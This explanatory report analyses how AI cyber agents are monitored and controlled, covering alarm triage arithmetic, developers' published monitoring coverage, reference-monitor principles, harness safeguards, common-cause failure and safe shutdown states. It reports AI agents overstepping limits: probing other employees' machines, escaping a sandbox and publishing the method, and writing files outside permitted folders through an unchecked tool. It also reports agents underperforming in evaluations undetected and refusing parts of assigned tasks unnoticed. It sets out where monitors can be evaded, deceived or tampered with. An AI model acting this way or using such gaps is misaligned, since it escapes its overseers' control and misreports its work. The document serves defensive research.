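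The severity ratings would not transfer easily to a cyber agent. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other live machines under its owner's account and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees, for no good reason. In another, it ran a command to end every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. An agent that did either in a hospital's network could cause serious harm.

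Reviewing sequences also takes much more computing power. If an operation has 1,000 steps and each adds 500 tokens to the record, the full record is 500,000 tokens. A monitor that reread the whole record after every step would process about 250 million tokens. Rereading after every 50 steps would cut this to about 5 million, but the agent could take up to 50 steps between reviews. Monitors can reduce the computation by keeping summaries, but a summary may omit the detail that would have connected an early step to a later one.

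Some sequences of requests span more than one session. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack can consist of requests that look harmless in isolation. Anthropic said it had caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. Keeping the data reduces privacy, and customers who pay for their data not to be kept may object.

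### False alarms when harm is rare

Almost everything a working agent does is harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Consider a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day:

$$\text{true alarms} = 10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 9{,}999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000$$

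Only about one alarm in 1,050 is true. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 834 hours a day, a full day's work for 104 people. Staff who find nothing wrong in a thousand alarms are likely to look less carefully at the next one. For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in a million.

Triage in stages can avoid this problem. A detector that uses little compute examines everything, a slower and more capable one examines what the first flags, and people receive only what remains. Suppose the company adds a second stage that keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms it receives and 1 per cent of the false ones, and a third that keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones.

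| Alarms remaining | True, per day | False, per day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second stage | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| After the third stage | 8.6 | 5 | 63% |

People now have about 14 alarms to review each day, which is seven hours of work even at half an hour each. But the whole system catches 86 per cent of harmful actions, down from 95 per cent with the first stage alone, so it misses about 1.4 a day instead of 0.5.

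These figures assume that the stages' errors are independent. If the first stage wrongly flags a legitimate but unusual security test, the second may well flag it too, and more false alarms will reach people. A harmful action disguised as routine could also get through several stages. Using different signals at each stage should help. For instance, the first could use activations and the second could compare the network log with the list of permitted targets.

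OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation classifiers run on every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each level. The investigators examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though this varies widely between workloads.

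Each stage also adds delay. If the second stage takes one minute and the third takes ten, a person receives the alarm at least 11 minutes after the action, plus any time it spends in a queue. With only two stages, the company would have 109 alarms a day, or about nine hours of work at five minutes each. If one reviewer worked an eight-hour shift each day, the queue would grow by about an hour of work every day.

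### What developers have published about their own monitoring

Most of the available figures come from AI companies that monitor agents used by their own staff. Much of this monitoring is offline, which means that reviewers examine actions after the agent has carried them out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline review of coding-agent use alongside checks on proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring. The blog post on the August report gives the share of internal traffic that its offline monitors sampled:

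| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking from common agent harnesses | All |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent harnesses | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor read only the model's output for the first two kinds of traffic, and both the prompt and the output for the rest. About half of the tokens from agent harnesses reached this fuller check at some point. A second stage filtered out false positives and sent about 50 trajectories a week to researchers for manual review.

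The low rates matter because, according to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If a monitor picks each request independently at that rate, it has only an 18 per cent chance of sampling any request from a harmful run of 100. Even then, the sampled request might not reveal the harm. In April 2026 Anthropic said it hoped to improve its coverage, and in August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

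OpenAI also had gaps in its monitoring until the summer of 2026. It concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor all use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for its results.) For the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this now includes use by outside customers.

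The published alarm rates are less informative. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's overview does not give the number of flags or the share that were false, so an outsider cannot tell how much work the flags would create for reviewers.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a larger gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are constructed records of harmful behaviour. GovAI points out that Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged these records, but not how often the records then passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only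 obvious cases.

The distinction matters because a harmful action has to get through the whole process before anyone responds:

$$P(\text{response}) = c \times m \times f \times r$$

Here $c$ is the share of activity monitored, $m$ is the monitor's catch rate, $f$ is the share of true alarms that survive filtering, and $r$ is the share that reviewers recognise as serious. If coverage is 50 per cent, the catch rate is 95 per cent, 80 per cent of true alarms survive filtering and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those, the result is only 34 per cent. GovAI asks companies to publish figures that would let outsiders estimate each variable, and to publish the time between an attack and its detection. It also warns that the estimates are reliable only to the extent that synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

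### Detection delay and the speed of the agent

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both stages take the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds can take 720 actions in that time, and 100 copies can take 72,000.

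OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a way past its sandbox. Even if the system had flagged the model's first suspicious attempt immediately, a response that took the full time allowed would have arrived at about the time the model got out. Stopping an agent also does not undo the effects of what it has already published. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public contribution on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries.

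Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, build this problem of time into their definition of losing control. Their test is whether people can constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A monitor is therefore fast enough only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

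The study used public documents and safety engineering methods to analyse a generic AI developer. The weak points it identified included a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long compared with how quickly an agent can act, and the limited capacity of human reviewers relative to the volume of code changes. It found that delay can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. The study identified possible failures but did not measure how often they occur at any company.

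The acceptable delay in detection depends on the action. An hour may be tolerable while an agent maps a network, because little of that work does immediate damage. Deleting a database takes seconds, so the harness can hold commands like this until a check has finished. A two-second check on every action would add 40 per cent to the running time of an agent that acts every five seconds. Checking only the riskiest 2 per cent of actions would add less than 1 per cent, but the operator would have to identify those actions in advance, and a harmful sequence might contain none of them.

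Some departures take much longer to detect because they do no visible damage. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic's agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Time to contain, one of Dehghantanha's proposed measures, would count the whole period until the agent can do no further harm, including any time before the first alarm.

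An agent that is out of contact with its operator has no human reviewers. At one action every five seconds, it takes 17,280 actions a day, so the monitor with a 0.1 per cent error rate would raise about 17 false alarms daily. If each one stopped the agent, no long operation could succeed. Running all three stages of the earlier example on board would reduce false stops to about one every 116 days. But the later stages need capable models and considerable computing power, which a covert agent on someone else's machines may not have.

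### Agents that behave differently in tests

Test tasks are useful only if an agent treats them like real work. A model that can recognise a test might follow its instructions there and depart from them later, or hide an ability by performing badly. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that Astra would do it unprompted.

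Operators can make tests harder for an agent to recognize by mixing them into its ordinary work. Old jobs with known answers make good tests because they came from real clients and contain the usual clutter. Operators can also compare test scores with results in the field. If an agent finds 90 per cent of the known weaknesses in tests but only half of those that human testers later find in clients' systems, something is wrong, whether the cause is concealment or a poor choice of tests.

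Poor tests may well be the more common cause. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the faults of its long-running model, which the company blamed on differences between the tests and actual use, including the length of the tasks. Its new evaluations, based on real failures, led to safer behaviour in deployment. But no set of tests will match real conditions completely, so monitoring has to continue while the agent works. An agent that behaves well in every test still has to act to do harm, and its actions can leave traces in logs of commands, connections and logins.

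### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. If the system that calculates rewards also reads the reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Webull reports Anthropic's estimate that reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7 per cent of training episodes for two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are intended to reduce this to below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic also says it modified the classifier it uses to monitor training so as not to encourage models to evade it.

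Changes in model design could have a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

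OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The company still regards keeping written reasoning monitorable as a core research goal, but it also wants ways to check alignment that do not depend on that reasoning.

If a model writes that it is bypassing a restriction, the operator has good reason to pause it. Reasoning that looks innocent should count for less as models gain more control over what they write, and it should never override an alarm from the network or credential logs. Activation classifiers can catch some of the misbehaviour that written reasoning doesn't reveal, but developers need examples of misbehaviour to build them, and reading the model's reasoning is one of the best ways to find those examples.

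## Keeping the monitor independent of the agent

Logs, written reasoning and activations are useful evidence only while the agent cannot interfere with the monitor that reads them. An agent, or an outsider who has taken control of it, might change the monitor's rules, records or verdicts. Either might also leave the monitor unaltered but deceive it with misleading text.

Either can be worse than having no monitor, because operators take silence as a good sign. Suppose one run in 100 goes wrong and a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad runs. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a run without an alarm was bad is

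$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. But if every bad run silences the monitor, a quiet run is no evidence at all, and the chance is still one in 100. An operator who trusted this monitor would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for such a mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and able to run any program. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permissions:

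$$\text{allow } (s, o, r) \iff r \in M[s, o]$$

Here $s$ is the program or user requesting access, $o$ is the resource requested, $r$ is the type of access (such as read or write), and $M$ is a table of permissions. For a cyber agent, $s$ could be the agent, $o$ a client's payroll database and $r$ "read".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that a user can alter protects nothing.
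- The system must always invoke it. Any program that is exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. It suspended its memory checks whenever the operating system was working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also warned against relying on break-in tests, because a failed attempt to break in leaves the system's security unknown.

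### How current harnesses measure up

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al.) grades the safeguards now used with AI agents against Anderson's requirements. The table gives some of the grades.

| Safeguard | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks, which let other software check tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
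| A formal policy enforced outside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the whole agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rules in a prompt work poorly because the model may not follow them and because hostile text in the same input can override them. Nobody can verify their effect either, since it depends on a neural network that people cannot fully inspect.

The grades for external safeguards describe what a good design can achieve, but real products can fall short. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that many checks covered individual tools rather than everything the agent could do. In all five runs of one test, Gemini CLI's model wrote a file outside its permitted folder by using a tool other than the file tool. In four of those runs, the file tool had already blocked the attempt. The file tool's check worked, but the harness did not always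 invoke it. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also rewrite their own settings files, although the team did not test whether the changes took effect.

These results come from three products running unattended with one model. The sample is also small, so five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. Codex CLI's stricter modes use the operating system's sandbox, which is closer to what Anderson intended.

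Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a model approve or refuse actions. The researchers simulated five faults, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both monitors blocked the action every time, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the right way to fail, but the monitors are not fully separate from the agent. Both read the text of the action under review. Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification and writes its verdict to a file that the agent can change. The researchers did not test how easily either monitor could be persuaded to approve a harmful action.

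Some newer designs aim to meet all of Anderson's requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a checkpoint between the model and its tools. ARM runs as a separate process and applies fixed rules in four layers, any of which can block a call. But it checks every call only if the model has no other route to the tools, which depends on how the operator installs ARM.

Other routes to a tool are less of a problem if the tool itself does part of the checking. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a prototype in which a tool carries out an action only if it comes with a signed permit for that exact action. The median decision took about 2.2 milliseconds, and the system refused or deferred the action in all 200 trials in which the checker timed out or was switched off. The results on coverage are harder to interpret. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded,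 but that coverage in normal operation was 99.93 per cent, and attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced by the test. If the gap were real, a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day would have 7,000 unchecked actions a day. These are a vendor's own measurements on a single workstation, so an independent test would be valuable.

### The onboard monitoring agent

An agent that is out of contact with its operator has to carry its monitor with it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's March 2026 report proposes a second agent that runs alongside the first, watches its internal state, outputs, memory and computing use, and periodically gives it test tasks.

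The institute's researchers suggest several ways to make the monitoring agent harder to compromise than the agent it watches. Each has a weakness.

| Design choice | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | One altered file corrupts both agents | Both models may have learned from the same poisoned data |
| Read-only access to outputs | The monitor passes information back or changes the agent's work | The outputs may contain text meant to deceive the monitor |
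| No shared memory | A false memory entry misleads both agents | The monitor may lack context that it needs |
| Its own runtime | A compromised harness disables the monitor | Both runtimes may depend on the same operating system and hardware |
| A narrower task and fewer tools | Attackers find many ways in | The monitor may not understand an unusual but harmful action |
| Higher privileges | The agent overrules or stops the monitor | Whoever captures the monitor gains its powers |

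With this separation, an attacker has to compromise two software systems instead of one. The researchers acknowledge, however, that none of these choices provides a robust guarantee. An opponent who controls the machine can attack the layer beneath both systems.

The privileges also create a risk. The proposal would let the monitor trigger the agent's self-destruct sequence, so an opponent who deceived the monitor could use it to destroy a healthy agent.

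The design meets Anderson's requirement for tamper resistance better than his others. It is weaker on constant invocation, because periodic tests leave gaps and a monitor that only reads outputs may see an action too late to prevent it. If the monitor is a language model, the design also fails the requirement that the monitor be small enough to test fully, since nobody can test it on every possible input. The onboard monitor is therefore better understood as a second line of defence than as a reference monitor.

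### Common-cause failure

Using two monitors seems an obvious way to catch more. If each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ per cent. But monitors often miss things for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to estimate its effect on two monitors is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

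Here $q$ is each monitor's miss rate and $\beta$ is the share of misses that have a common cause. If $\beta$ is 30 per cent, the result is $0.03 + 0.07^2 \approx 3.5$ per cent, or three and a half times the independent figure. Extending the calculation to a third monitor, and assuming that the common cause defeats all of them, gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | One monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors |
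|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

With a 30 per cent share, the third monitor adds very little, and even a hundred monitors would miss 3 per cent. Operators would do better to look for what the existing monitors have in common. For example, two monitors that read a log written by the agent's harness will both miss anything the harness leaves out. Taking one monitor's data from separate network equipment would remove that shared cause.

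Operators can estimate the overlap by running both monitors on the same set of known harmful records. In a set of 1,000, they would expect about 10 records to get past both monitors if the monitors' errors were independent, and about 35 if 30 per cent of the errors had a common cause. A set of 100 would be too small, because the expected counts of 1 and 3.5 would be hard to tell apart.

The calculation also assumes that harmful actions are not chosen to exploit the monitors' weaknesses. An adversary who discovers a weakness that both monitors share can exploit it repeatedly, and both may then miss every harmful action. Average miss rates are therefore more useful for estimating the risk from accidents than from attacks.

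### Monitors built on the agent's own model

The cheapest capable monitor is often a second copy of the agent's model with different instructions. It has the same capabilities as the agent, and the operator doesn't have to obtain or secure another set of weights. The institute's report allows this arrangement, with added measures to keep the copies from colluding.

A second copy is most useful when the fault lies in what the agent has read. If the agent has wrongly concluded from a planted note that another company's server belongs to the client, a copy that starts from the signed list of targets and has not read the note may well detect the mistake. The same is true if the software dropped the agent's limits while condensing the agent's memory. The operator has to restrict what the monitor reads to keep this advantage, because a monitor that receives the agent's full history also receives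 the planted note.

A copy of the agent is a much less useful monitor when the fault is in the weights. A backdoor in the agent is also in the monitor, and a trigger phrase in the agent's output could activate both. If the agent has a secret loyalty, both copies would favour the same outsider. Nearly all misses then have a common cause, so the second copy adds almost nothing.

Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap but does not guarantee independence. Developers often train on the same public material, so poisoned text in a code repository could reach both models. Different models may also accept the same misleading explanation.

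### The dilemma between simplicity and capability

Choosing a monitor therefore involves a dilemma:

1. A monitor adds little protection against an adversary unless it is harder to subvert than the agent.
2. Simple monitors are harder to subvert, because people can test them thoroughly and text cannot persuade them.
3. Whether a cyber agent's action is harmful often depends on its purpose, which a simple monitor cannot judge.
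4. A monitor that can judge purpose has to interpret much of the same material as the agent, so it must be a capable model too.
5. A capable model can be deceived, poisoned or misaligned, so it needs a monitor of its own.

If all this is right, operators have to choose between a monitor that misses some kinds of harm and an endless chain of monitors.

A system in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) is at the simple end of the range. It checks every tool call without a model and decides from a single string of text, so anyone can replay the decision and get the same answer. But it considers only one action at a time, so it would miss harm that depends on a sequence of actions. *Kairos* (2026) supports the third premise, arguing that a monitor cannot specify intent in advance, and that one limited to yes or no must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

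The third premise has limits, however. A simple monitor can recognise many harmful actions without knowing their purpose, such as sending confidential files out of a network or connecting to a machine outside the list of permitted targets. The protection simple rules can provide depends on how much of the harm comes from such actions.

The fifth premise also overstates the problem. A monitor needs oversight in proportion to what it can do. If it has no tools and can only raise an alarm, subverting it leads to a missed or false alarm, whereas a subverted agent can attack a network. Such a monitor doesn't need another monitor watching it if something simpler limits the damage. A monitor that can destroy the agent or issue credentials needs much closer oversight.

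### Rules enforced outside any model

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tested how much a monitor can catch without judging purpose. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its outgoing network requests. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules allow every action, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

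The system also keeps track of sensitive data. Every file has a label, and copying a file $s$ to a new location $d$ updates the label there:

$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \ell(d)$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ is the label of the original file, $\ell(d)$ is the label of the destination folder, and $\sqcup$ combines them into the least restrictive label that covers both. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the system allows the first and blocks the second because the file's label has changed.

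Across 344 adversarial runs on two benchmarks for coding agents, the system blocked every attack within its scope. It wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other. This is strong evidence that fixed rules can stop a wide range of attacks, including some that unfold over many steps. The perfect score does not cover attacks that break no rule about data or access, where purpose matters most. Sistla and colleagues say no formal safeguard could prevent these attacks without making the agent less useful.

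A 5 per cent error rate already makes the agent noticeably less useful, since it interrupts one harmless task in 20. The system also depends on a large amount of other software. Sistla and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language that lets people prove statements about programs, and can prove, for instance, that a policy never allows network access after the agent reads a secret file. The proofs do not cover the translation from operating-system calls to actions, which the team checked with randomly generated tests, or the operating system's kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, including its drivers, so the complete mechanism is far larger than the one Anderson considered too big to test.

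A cyber agent would create a further difficulty because many of its effects occur on other people's machines. The system could observe a request to a client's server but not what the server did with it. It could still enforce rules about permitted targets, but would need a monitor on those targets to enforce rules about what happens there.

### What layers and human review cost

Operators can combine fixed rules with a capable model. The arrangement is safest if the model can refuse actions that the rules allow but cannot permit actions that the rules forbid. If the rules catch 70 per cent of harmful actions and the model catches 90 per cent of the rest, together they catch $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 97$ per cent. An attacker who gains complete control of the model's verdicts can reduce this only to the 70 per cent that the rules catch.

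Each layer adds refusals and delay, as well as more software to secure. If the rules wrongly refuse 5 per cent of harmless tasks and the model independently refuses 2 per cent of the others, almost 7 per cent of harmless tasks are refused. *Kairos* gives the monitor more time to decide by holding an action's effects and releasing them later if they pass its checks. This suits changes to files better than a live intrusion test, where the agent often needs an answer from a remote machine before it can choose its next step. The monitor also has to report any refusal to the agent, or the agent may carry on as if the action had succeeded.

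People can judge an action's purpose and share few technical faults with the agent, but they are slow. If an agent acts every five seconds, checking each action for one minute would take 288 hours for every day it runs. *L3M* (2026) proposes that a reviewer agent discuss each action that needs review with the agent that proposed it, and that a person step in only if the two reach a stalemate. This saves a great deal of work, but two agents with the same flaw may agree on a harmful action, and no person would see it. Sending a random 1 per cent of all actions to a person would help reveal such cases and would take just under three hours a day for each agent. The sample would catch repeated faults much more reliably than a single disastrous action.

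Reviewers also need a trustworthy record. Li and colleagues call for a log of every tool call that links each action to the input that caused it. They want the log kept outside the agent, which must not be able to alter it. When an agent operates without contact, its onboard monitor has to settle doubtful cases alone. The institute's researchers want the monitor to err on the side of shutting the agent down, even if more operations fail.

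## What counts as a safe state for a cyber agent

A safe state is a condition in which a system does no further serious harm even if left unattended, as when a lift is held by its brakes. Shutting an agent down when in doubt is sensible only if a stopped agent is less dangerous than a running one, which isn't always true of cyber agents. For example, an agent that stops partway through disconnecting a hospital network leaves the network in an unsafe state.

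### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when something goes wrong, but a state that is harmless to one person may be dangerous to another. Electric door locks come in two kinds for this reason. A fail-safe lock opens when the power fails, so people can escape a fire. A fail-secure lock stays shut, which protects whatever is behind the door. Neither approach works for an aircraft's controls, because switching them off at 10,000 metres would be fatal. They have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, if necessary with reduced performance.

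Cyber agents can need any of the three. An agent that drafts security reports can simply stop. If an agent that approves logins fails, the operator has to choose between letting everyone in and locking everyone out, including the staff who would repair it. An agent that blocks attacks on a hospital has to be fail-operational, or something else has to take over its work immediately.

### How other machines stop

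IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. Each has a rough counterpart for an agent.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | The operating system kills the agent's process |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The harness completes or undoes open changes, then ends the process |
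| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The harness holds all new actions but keeps the agent's memory and connections |

A heavy saw blade may coast for longer after a Category 0 stop cuts its power than it would if a motor braked it, so Category 0 is not always the safest option. However, a controlled stop needs something trustworthy to carry it out. If the operator suspects that an agent is hijacked, the harness has to clean up instead, because the agent might use the extra time to do more damage.

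A watchdog timer handles software that freezes. The timer counts down, and the software has to reset it regularly. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the hardware restarts the machine. This catches an agent that is stuck, but an agent that is busily attacking the wrong company would reset the timer on schedule. (Timers can also end an agent whose operator has gone silent, which is a separate use.)

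For self-driving cars, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that the car reaches when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than the middle lane of a motorway, so the car may have to keep driving for a while before it can stop safely. If a rocket strays off course, a safety officer or an onboard computer can shut down its engines or destroy it, which is called flight termination. This has to happen while the debris would still land in an empty area. Like flight termination, deleting an agent sacrifices the system to protect everyone else, but it does not undo the changes the agent has made to other computers.

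### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested mechanism overrides a controller that nobody can fully verify. The controller can be a person, as it was here, or a neural network.

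The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a much faster one. They let the fast program reorder the list, without letting it add, delete or change any item, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

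In controlling a vehicle, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex asks instead whether the system could still recover after carrying it out:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{complex}}) \in R \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $f(x, u)$ is the state that command $u$ would lead to, and $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the system starts in $R$, it stays there whatever the complex controller outputs, because every command that passes the check keeps it in $R$, and so does every command from the simple controller.

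The set $R$ is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it will. With speed $v$, maximum braking $a$ and distance $d$ to the wall, the car is recoverable only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least that far from the point where it has to stop, while it still looks fine. Aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air can fall back on circling in a clear area, and spacecraft can fall back on a safe orbit.

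The simple controller can be much less capable than the complex one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller may only brake, hover or hold a low speed. Sha writes that the Boeing 777's backup controller derives from control laws for the older 747, and that the more sophisticated normal controller is supposed to stay within the conditions the backup can handle.

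This design is attractive for AI agent safety because the proof does not get harder as the complex controller gets more complex. A language model with a trillion weights could replace the pilot if someone can work out $R$.

### Why this transfers badly to networks

Simplex requires knowledge of the current state, a way to predict the effect of the next action, a known set of recoverable states, and a trusted controller that can recover the system from them. All four are hard to obtain in a computer network.

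*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders of real networks get only a partial, noisy and often late view of the network's state. Predictions are also poor. Engineers can use physics to calculate how far a car travels while braking, but there is no comparable law for predicting whether an old server will come back after a restart. Recovery may depend on a backup that nobody has tried to restore, and even with a good backup, there is no known simple program for bringing an arbitrary network back to health. Intruders make all of this worse because they can react to what the defender does, for example by deleting the backups.

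Software researchers mostly accept that the fit is poor. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) recommends Simplex and watchdogs as models but leaves open how to adapt them to language-model agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that such agents can fail in an open-ended range of ways, so nobody can list them all at design time. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a Simplex-like gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate reliably enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic.

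The method works better where a trusted fallback already exists. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, lets learned agents make proposals and falls back on validated tools, such as an established collision-avoidance algorithm. The method also suits some network tasks. Many routers can automatically undo a new configuration unless an engineer confirms it within a few minutes, so a change that locks the engineer out is reversed. Tether, which runs an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the files, similarly makes file changes recoverable. An operator could run an agent under a form of Simplex for tasks like these and require approval for anything else.

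Another difference is that braking stops a car, while an agent's work often continues after the agent stops. Programs it launched keep running, scheduled jobs start on time, and other companies' systems go on processing its requests.

### Four cases where stopping is not enough

For a penetration-testing agent, a safe state is one where the client's network is no weaker than before the test. Partway through a test, the agent may have created an administrator account on the client's server and left a remote connection open for the next stage. If the operator kills the agent then, both remain, and a criminal who finds them can use them. The only list of what needs cleaning up may be in the agent's memory, which a careless shutdown deletes.

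To prepare for this, the operator can have the harness log each account, file and connection before creating it, and keep the log outside the agent. A simple clean-up program can then work through the log. The program needs its own credentials so that revoking the agent's doesn't lock it out too.

A safe state is harder to define for a hospital's defensive agent. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that begin containing an intrusion on their own in near real time. Suppose one detects malicious software and starts to disconnect the hospital's eight network segments, but a monitor stops it after the third. The laboratory may now be cut off from the wards while the infected server is still connected to the pharmacy. Leaving the network this way exposes the hospital to harm from both the attack and the defence. Reversing the agent's changes would reconnect infected machines, and letting the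 agent continue is unwise if the monitor stopped it for good reason. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a wrong defensive action can disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an adversary.

This agent has no safe state of its own, so somebody or something has to take over. Staff could write a fixed isolation plan in which each step leaves the hospital able to treat patients. One step might be to cut the internet connection before any internal links, but only if no clinical system depends on an outside service. The plan would serve as the simple controller in Simplex. It would handle an unusual attack worse than a good agent would, but doctors and technicians could check it beforehand.

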